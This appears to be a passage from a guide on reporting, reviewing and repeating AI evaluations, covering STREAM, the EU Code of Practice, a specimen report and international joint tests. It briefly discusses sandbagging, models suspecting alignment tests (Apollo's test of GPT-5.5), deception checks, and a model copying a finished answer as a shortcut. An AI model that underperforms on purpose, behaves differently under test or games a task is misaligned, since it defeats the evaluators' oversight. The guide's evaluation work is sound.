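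3. **Model version and safeguards.** If the evaluator tested an earlier version than the one on sale, or one with different safeguards, the score may not apply to the product.
4. **Elicitation.** The prompts, tools, scaffold, budget and hours of tuning help readers judge whether more effort would have raised the score.
5. **Scoring and its validation.** This part covers the grader, its error rates and any change from a benchmark's usual method. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked both models to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement.
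6. **Results with uncertainty.** Each score needs an interval, the number of trials and something to compare it with. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, which is also something a report should mention.
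7. **Deviations from the registered plan.** For each change, readers need the reason and whether anyone had seen the scores when the evaluator made it.
8. **Transcript findings.** These include shortcuts, refusals, broken tasks and signs of evaluation awareness, with their effect on the score. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.4, whose time horizon METR first put at roughly 13 hours. Excluding successes that came from shortcuts lowered it to about 6.
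9. **Limitations.** "Results may not generalise" is true of every evaluation. "The tasks include no phone calls" helps a manager decide what to do.
10. **Conflicts of interest.** Readers should know who paid, who had access to the tasks beforehand, and whether the provider could change or block the report.

Transcript findings can change how far readers trust a reassuring score, so readers need to see both. OpenAI describes a test in which the evaluation organisation Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which suggests that it was not deliberately underperforming. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition.

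### A reporting standard with 28 criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, turns a list like this into criteria that readers can check a report against. Eight people wrote it, consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks.

| Group | Criteria | One thing a report must contain |
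|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of attacker and the ability that the test concerns |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | Who wrote the answer key and who checked it |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active |
| Performance | 3 | The uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baselines | 5 | Who the human participants were, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | 5 | How long the safety team had to consider the results before release |

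For most criteria, a developer earns half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and a full point for adding further details. For example, a developer earns half a point for giving a confidence interval and a full point for also giving the number of runs in a form that is easy to read. The information must be in the report itself, so a human baseline in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count if the developer leaves it out.

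Under STREAM, a report is insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. This seems too strict, because one criterion requires a forecast of how the model will perform over the next few months. A report that omits this forecast falls short just as one that omits the number of questions does, though omitting the number of questions harms a reader's understanding far more. Knowing which criteria a report misses is therefore more useful than knowing how many it meets.

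Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had also worked on STREAM, applied it to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. They used 23 criteria, apparently because some of STREAM's 28 are alternatives to each other, such as those for human graders and for model judges. At least one report partly satisfied 16 of the 23, and at least one fully satisfied eight.

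Individual evaluations did worse. The o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Claude Opus 4's best result was 11 of 23, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 5 of 19. None of the companies gave an example question, provided full details of elicitation, or said what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

All three reports predate STREAM, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The figures are a baseline from 2025 and may not describe current reports. The researchers also accept that others could reasonably have judged some criteria differently.

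A developer can state in advance what evidence would change its conclusion. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample wording for an imaginary developer. In it, a model reaches one risk threshold if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A report could then give the model's measured result next to the eight-hour threshold. METR presents this threshold as an illustration, and developers can choose others.

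### How complete public reporting is

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) looked at reporting across many more models and fields. It first reviewed 52 papers from 2020 to 2025 and extracted 730 recommendations and other points about evaluation practice, which it grouped under five headings: design, preparation before the run, execution, the later life of the evaluation, and reporting and publication. The fourth covers matters that a one-off report easily omits, such as who will maintain the tasks and when to repeat the test.

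Reporting and transparency came up in 44% of the 730 items, and the instruments used to run evaluations in only 2%. These counts show what researchers write about most, not which practices improve evaluations. Researchers may have written too little about how evaluators do the work.

Ghosh and colleagues then built a public tool that combines descriptions of benchmarks, records of runs and information about models. It covers about 102,000 results. Researchers see a list of missing settings, while policymakers see a plain-language statement that nobody has documented how the evaluator prompted the model.

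| Measure | Finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic setting, such as temperature or the maximum length of an answer | 96.5% | The tool may have missed settings that developers published elsewhere |
| Basic settings given when a developer and an outsider reported the same model on the same benchmark | Developers 0.0%, outsiders 16.6% | Only 180 such cases |
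| Documentation for the median benchmark | 10.7%, or 3 of 28 fields | Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a detailed description in the tool |
| Combinations of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% | The database is not a complete census |

The third figure is the easiest to misread. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a detailed description in the tool scored 93% for completeness, and those without one scored 11%. The low median therefore seems to show mainly that most benchmarks had no such description. Their creators may have documented them well in papers the tool did not include.

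The missing settings are a more serious problem, even if the true share is somewhat lower. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether the model, the prompt or the grader explains the gap. A score labelled "MATH" may also come from either the 500-problem version or only its advanced problems. Ghosh and colleagues therefore trace each score to the exact benchmark, subset and scoring rule.

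An evaluation can be fully documented and still be unsound. A developer could describe a broken grader in full detail and satisfy every criterion in STREAM, which covers only the quality of reporting. Ghosh and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation. For this reason, they assign no grades or pass marks, but they admit they can't prevent this misreading.

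### What the EU Code requires

The AI Office's Code of Practice commits signatories to producing a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk, although one report may cover several related models. On evaluations, it must contain:

- all results relevant to the model's systemic risks;
- the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and how the provider ran each evaluation;
- comparisons between model versions and settings, and with human baselines where these apply;
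- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any other transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk;
- the access and resources that internal and external evaluators had;
- available reports from external evaluators, or a justification for not involving any.

Random samples stop a provider from choosing only flattering examples, but five are too few to reveal most problems. If the insurer's evaluator drew five of the new model's 200 trials at random, the sample would have only about a 27% chance of including at least one of the 12 shortcuts. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

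The provider must also explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The provider has to update the report if one of these conditions occurs or if new developments undermine the external validity of its evaluations. It must send updates on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. Each update needs a version number and a list of changes.

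The AI Office should normally receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. A provider acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report straight away. The interim report has to justify the release but can omit the full evaluation results, so people may be using a model for three weeks before the regulator can examine those results. The public may see even less, because the Code commits providers to publishing only summaries "as necessary".

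### A specimen report

The insurer's report can be much shorter. This example uses results from one trial per task. Its intervals assume a within-family correlation of 0.3 for both single scores and the difference between the models.

> We could not establish that the new model completes at least half of the company's routine office work, or that it does better than the older model. The company will hand over this work only if the lower end of a 95% interval for the success rate is above 50%, a standard we registered before the run. The work consists of written requests that a trained clerk would finish within two hours, excluding phone calls and decisions on whether to pay claims. We drew 200 tasks, in 40 families of five, from a typical month's requests. One task of average difficulty was "Remove the duplicate customers from this file and send the branch manager the corrected total." The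 appendix contains that file, an accepted answer, and the exact versions and settings of the systems we tested. We tested both models from 2 to 6 November with their ordinary safeguards, a browser, a spreadsheet program and a copy of the records program. We spent equal time tuning prompts for each model, on 40 other tasks. Programs graded 160 tasks, and clerks graded the other 40, all letters, without knowing which model had written them. The new model completed 120 tasks, or 60% (95% interval 49.9–70.1%), and the older model completed 108, or 54%. The difference is 6 percentage points (−4 to +16). We had planned five trials per task but ran one, because the provider brought forward the older model's retirement. Nobody had seen any scores when we made this change. In 12 of its successes, the new model copied a finished spreadsheet that we had left in a shared folder. If these count as failures,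 its score is 54% (44–64%), the same as the older model's. We found no shortcuts by the older model. We did not rerun the 12 tasks, because the plan allows no new trials once we know the scores. With one trial per task, we cannot tell whether the model always fails on the same requests. Every task came with the right documents, which real customers sometimes forget to send. The company paid for the evaluation. The provider did not see the tasks beforehand and had no right to review this report.

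### Wording the conclusion

A manager with little time might shorten all this to a single sentence, and the evaluator should provide one that the data support.

| Overclaiming | Supported by the data |
|---|---|
| The new model can do 60% of office work and outperforms its predecessor. | The new model completed 60% of 200 routine office tasks (95% interval 49.9–70.1%), or 54% if 12 shortcuts count as failures. This does not establish that it can do at least half of such work, or that it is better than its predecessor. |

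The first version presents a result on 200 tasks as a fact about office work, including phone calls, which nobody tested. It also leaves out the uncertainty and the shortcuts, and treats a 6-point lead as established when the data are compatible with the older model being slightly better.

"The new model cannot do half of the work" would be another overclaim, because the interval extends to 70%. "The two models are equally good" would also be an overclaim, because the new model could be well ahead.

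The report should give the lower end as 49.9%, because readers who see "50–70%" might think that the model had just met the standard. It should also describe the result as very close, since a within-family correlation of 0.29 instead of 0.3 would have put the lower end just above 50%. The report should advise the company to test more tasks, about 415 by the earlier calculation.

### What to withhold, and from whom

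Evaluators have two good reasons to withhold material. Publishing the tasks and answers risks contamination, and some details, such as a laboratory protocol or a method for bypassing safeguards, could help someone do harm. Companies may also want to protect commercially valuable elicitation methods, but that is a weaker reason to prevent outsiders from checking a safety claim. Reed and colleagues suggest showing the full methods to an independent party who can confirm that they were adequate.

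The two good reasons for withholding details usually don't apply to the whole report. The number of tasks, the scoring method and the confidence interval rarely help an attacker. Evaluators can publish part of even a hazardous question. STREAM gives an invented example that removes the name of the pathogen and the steps of the protocol but keeps the question's structure, the approximate length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test. Publishing one example also carries a much lower risk of contamination than publishing the whole set.

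Disclosure in tiers gives each group what it can safely use:

| Who has access | What they receive | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The claim, a redacted example, settings, scores, intervals and limitations | Whether the conclusion follows from the reported results |
| Vetted reviewers | The full tasks, answer keys and transcripts, under a confidentiality agreement | Whether the tasks and the grading are sound |
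| A regulator or government institute | Hazardous details and ways round the safeguards as well | Whether the withheld evidence supports the risk assessment |

STREAM doesn't penalise a developer for withholding sensitive details if an independent party has seen them and the report includes that party's statement. The public then has to trust the reviewer, so the statement should include the reviewer's name, which files they saw, what they checked and where they disagreed. "An external expert reviewed our tests" gives readers almost nothing to judge. The EU Code helps by letting external evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

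A sealed task set protects the test. An independent organisation holds the tasks, and the evaluator publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the file. A reviewer who later receives the file can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the tasks since the run, but not to check whether the tasks are good. Once a new set replaces the old one, the evaluator can publish the old tasks, unless they are hazardous, so that anyone can look for mistakes.

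### The cost of reporting

Writing all this down takes time, often just before a release, when the safety team has little to spare. Ghosh and colleagues point out that forms and checklists duplicate work and that developers have rarely adopted them widely. Even a thorough standard doesn't help readers if developers don't use it.

STREAM is designed to add little work. Developers can describe the settings common to all their tests just once, and many criteria need only a few sentences. Its template is three pages long. It also asks for an account of what the evaluator did, which takes much less work than further evaluation. For example, a developer that never checked its model judge against people can say so.

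Software could do some of the writing. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal despite the similar name, suggests tools that draft parts of a report from technical documentation for the developer to check. The run records already contain the versions, settings and missing trials, so a program could copy these into the report with fewer errors than a person. *EvalCards* also suggests that reports should not require evaluations that need excessive computing power.

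Providers can also avoid writing the same report several times. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the policy research institute IAPS, offers one format for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally. The format is meant to satisfy California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code together. The Code also lets small and medium-sized signatories give less detail where their size requires it.

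The effort that goes into a report should depend on the decision it supports. If a team is comparing two prompts for its own use, a page of notes is enough. When a provider uses a result to justify releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon, the report deserves a few more days of writing, because that is little work compared with the evaluation itself and outsiders have no other way to judge the claim. An evaluator with only an hour should first write down the exact system, the claim, the number of tasks, the scoring method, the uncertainty interval and any problem that changed the score. The team can add most of the rest later if it has kept its records, but it can't recover a model version or setting that it never saved.

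## Checking and repeating someone else's evaluation

Suppose a second insurer wants to know whether it can rely on the result in the first insurer's report. Its reviewer took no part in the evaluation and has only a few days. They should start with questions they can answer from the report alone and whose answers could end the review immediately, and leave anything that needs computing time until last.

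| Question | Evidence to ask for | Stop relying on the result if |
|---|---|---|
| Does the claim match what the tasks measure? | The claim, the definition of the construct and several complete tasks | The claim covers work that none of the tasks contains |
| Did anyone check the tasks and the grader? | Scores for correct and empty answers; the grader's error rates on answers that people also scored | Nobody checked, or empty answers pass |
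| Did the model get a fair chance? | Prompts, tools, refusals, and scores at a larger budget | The report concludes that the model can't do the work after one plain prompt, or counts refusals as inability |
| Do the uncertainty and the transcripts support the conclusion? | The result of every trial, the method behind the interval, and a random sample of transcripts | The conclusion holds at one end of the interval but not the other, or nobody read the successes |
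| Can anyone repeat any part? | Saved answers, code and version numbers | Outsiders can check nothing, and no named reviewer has done so |

Whether a fault in an evaluation invalidates its conclusion depends on the claim. Weak prompting can make a model fail at a task it is able to do, so it undermines only claims that the model can't do the task. A lenient grader undermines only claims that the model can, because it may count failures as successes.

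### Working through the questions

The claim takes only minutes to check. If half of the second insurer's work happens by phone, the reviewer can stop, because the first insurer's evaluation excluded phone calls. The reviewer should also compare any summary with the full results. For example, the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, a short account of a test of AI agents, states that Model F became less accurate as the temperature rose while Model E hardly changed. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), has the names the other way round, with Model E's average score on one benchmark falling by about 39% between the lowest temperature and the highest, so the mistake is probably in the summary.

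To check the tasks, the reviewer should attempt two or three of them. In the test of agents, the instructions for one hacking exercise gave a file's name as `encrypt.txt` instead of `encrypt.py`. Four of the ten attempts failed for this reason, and anyone who had tried the exercise would have noticed the mistake.

It is harder to judge whether the model had a fair chance. Model E used up its token budget in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the budget hardly changed its success rate because the model mostly repeated itself. The reviewer should therefore ask for scores at a larger budget, because the number of attempts that reached the limit can wrongly suggest that the budget was too small.

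The most useful single file is a spreadsheet with one row per trial. The reviewer can use it to:

- **Check the arithmetic.** With 200 tasks and one trial each, every success adds half a point. A score of 61.3% is therefore impossible, and some trials must be missing.
- **Recalculate the interval**, allowing for families of tasks.
- **Find tasks that always fail.** Both models failed one hacking exercise in all ten attempts. The transcripts showed that an agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser.

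Faults in the environment may affect one model more than another. Seah and colleagues searched the failed attempts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and found them in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. A matching phrase doesn't prove that a fault caused the failure, but a reviewer should look into a difference this large before accepting that Model E is better.

The reviewer should also read some successes. If they pick 30 of 120 at random and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that no more than nine of the 120 are faulty. Nine faulty successes would lower a score of 60% to 55.5%.

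### Three ways to repeat an evaluation

| What the reviewer does | If the results agree | If they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the same code on the same tasks | The score did not come from a lucky run or a copying error, but any bug is still there | Chance, a change in the model or the service, or incomplete records |
| Rebuilds the evaluation from its description, with the same tasks | The score does not depend on one team's code, but any faulty tasks are still there | A bug in either version, or a choice that the description leaves out |
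| Tests the same claim with new tasks | The claim holds beyond the original tasks | The original tasks were unrepresentative or the model had seen them, or the new tasks differ in difficulty |

Repeated evaluations normally give somewhat different results. Under the earlier assumptions (one trial per task, half of the variance due to luck, a within-family correlation of 0.3), two runs of the same 200 tasks should differ by less than 7 points 19 times out of 20. Runs on two different sets of 200 tasks should differ by less than 14 points equally often. So if the second insurer writes its own tasks and the model completes 50% of them, that result does not contradict the original 60%.

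If every answer in a rerun matches the original word for word, the software may have reused saved answers instead of calling the model.

The older model has been retired, so the second insurer can only rescore its saved answers. The insurer can test the new model on its own tasks. This is the most expensive option, but also the most informative because the insurer wants to know how the model handles the insurer's own work.

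The AI Office's Code of Practice counts successful reproduction by independent third parties as one sign that an evaluation is reproducible. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model's release and give it to the AI Office on request.

### Three international exercises

Governments have tried repeating one another's evaluations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, held its first joint exercise in October and November 2024. Its paper *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks.

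On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the US, UK and Singapore institutes all gave the model eight worked examples, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. But Singapore measured 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The institutes had to share code and logs to find out why. Their programs extracted the final answer differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, so more than half of the failures it first recorded had come from its testing method.

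The results also differed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, but this time the institutes had chosen different prompts on purpose:

| Institute | Worked examples | Reasoning before the answer | Instructions | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |

These scores are all correct measurements of the same model under different conditions, and the Network found it helpful to report the whole range. But the US changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so the comparison can't show which change helped more.

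The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, with contributions from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Because of this exercise, the third one used two model judges instead of one and kept their verdicts out of the human graders' main worksheets so that the verdicts would not influence the graders.

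The third exercise, whose results came out in July 2025, covered agents and had two parts. In the first, Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and other institutes translated the tasks and graded the results. One automated judge disagreed with the human graders in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. The judges were usually more lenient, for example when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The human graders also varied in how readily they called a case impossible to assess, and translation errors broke some tools. A gap in results between two languages could therefore come from the graders or the translation as well as from the model.

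In the second part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on hacking exercises. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms the AI Office's role. The three bodies began with the same settings and then changed them one at a time. The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, and a higher temperature worsened only Model E's performance. Seah and colleagues suggest that Model F was less sensitive to temperature because other settings already limited its choice of words, so the difference may not come from the models themselves.

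These effects are smaller than those in the first exercise, in which differences in method moved scores by 5 to 9 points. A likely explanation is that some of the earlier differences determined whether a correct answer counted. The agents could work around many of the later changes. For example, when the evaluators removed the Python tool, the agents ran Python from the command line.

### What outside evaluators need

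Repeating a test on an unreleased model requires the provider's cooperation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access:

- **Black-box:** the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning.
- **Grey-box:** they can also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next token, and fine-tune the model on their own data.
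- **White-box:** they can inspect and change the model's internal calculations.

Deeper access to a model allows better measurements. An evaluator can use token probabilities to estimate how often a model would give a particular answer, instead of sampling it hundreds of times. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't reveal.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for access to both the version of the model that the provider will release and a version not trained to refuse requests. It also asks that evaluators be able to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model, talk regularly with the provider's staff and see internal results. The EU Code lists similar kinds of access but requires them only "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box for significant jumps in capability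 and white-box for the largest jumps. This is their interpretation of the Code, which the AI Office has not necessarily adopted.

Evaluators often get less time than the 20 business days, or four weeks, that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In its comparison of November 2025, the Future of Life Institute collected these details, many of them from the companies' own survey answers:

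| Company | Longest access before release | Safeguards removed for evaluators | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not given | Not given | After company review, possibly with redactions |
| OpenAI | 2–3 weeks | Filters and training to refuse | Free for tests of the released model; earlier tests need approval |
| Google DeepMind | 3–5 weeks | Filters | Not given; its own staff write the reports |
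| xAI | Over 5 weeks | Filters and training to refuse | After company review, possibly with redactions |
| Z.ai | Not given | Filters and training to refuse | Free after release |

The times are the longest any evaluator received, so typical times may be shorter. The institute found no mention of outside testing by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. It also reports that OpenAI makes the final decision on what its own publications include from outside evaluations. A reviewer should therefore ask for the evaluator's own report, such as the one METR published on GPT-5.

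Under the Code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and must reach its conclusions free from the provider's control. The definition doesn't say whether a fee creates financial dependence. One fee probably doesn't, but an evaluator that earns most of its income from a single provider would be hard to call independent. The Code also forbids signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's express permission. This protects private tasks from ending up in training data.

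A signatory can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptable. It can also do so if it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

In its May 2026 statement on third-party evaluations, OpenAI promises evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models. It also gives them access to the models' reasoning when they need it to look for deception or sandbagging, and METR and Apollo have used this access since GPT-5. OpenAI asks evaluators to include at least one baseline run with Codex, its coding agent. The statement does not set a minimum testing time or give evaluators a right to publish.

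Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand that providers give it access to their models, as the Future of Life Institute explains. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for example when a provider's documents are not enough to assess compliance.

### Why providers limit access

Security is the main concern about giving evaluators deep access to a model. Token probabilities can reveal details of the model's design, and someone could misuse a version without safeguards. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can have even deep access through an interface while the model stays on the provider's servers. Temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms reduce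 the risk further, as they do in other industries.

Confidentiality agreements can create a new problem if they also cover the findings. An agreement can protect the model's design and hazardous details and still let the evaluator publish the score, the method and any disagreement with the provider.

Providers also have limited staff to support outside tests, and long tests can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend one contact person for each evaluation and standard terms to shorten negotiations. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar version of the model. This would save time before release, but nobody has established how similar the two versions must be.

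Charnock and colleagues also argue that, because companies often volunteer for outside evaluation, the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the drawbacks. This argument is weak because volunteering shows only that companies find the present, limited access worthwhile. The case for deeper access depends more on whether the safeguards work without too much burden, which providers and evaluators could test on one model before agreeing to more.

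### What to keep when time or money is short

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it an open question which practices evaluators with limited resources should prioritise. The order below is therefore a judgement. It starts with checks that need few resources and could reverse the evaluation's conclusion.

1. Write down the claim and the result that would change the decision.
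2. Run a correct answer and an empty answer through the grader for every task.
3. Have someone outside the team attempt a few tasks of each kind.
4. Fix obvious faults in the prompt and tools, using separate tasks.
5. Read a random sample of successes and failures.
6. Calculate an interval that allows for families of tasks.
7. Save every answer, setting and version number, so that someone else can do the remaining checks later.

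A good way to save money is to run fewer repeated trials, unless the decision depends on consistency. In the third joint exercise, ten attempts per task gave little more certainty than five. Evaluators can also skip testing small changes in wording and comparing extra models.

Evaluators can also save time by starting with quick automated tests and continuing only if the results are worrying or surprising. The AI Security Institute described such a system, with automated tests that take a few days and expert studies that can take several weeks. But a quick test may miss an ability, and then nobody runs the longer study. For dangerous abilities, evaluators should therefore put more effort into elicitation, even if they have to test fewer abilities.

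If the budget still doesn't cover the seven checks, the evaluator should narrow the claim. The first insurer could have tested only spreadsheet work, with 100 carefully checked tasks, and left letters and web forms for later.
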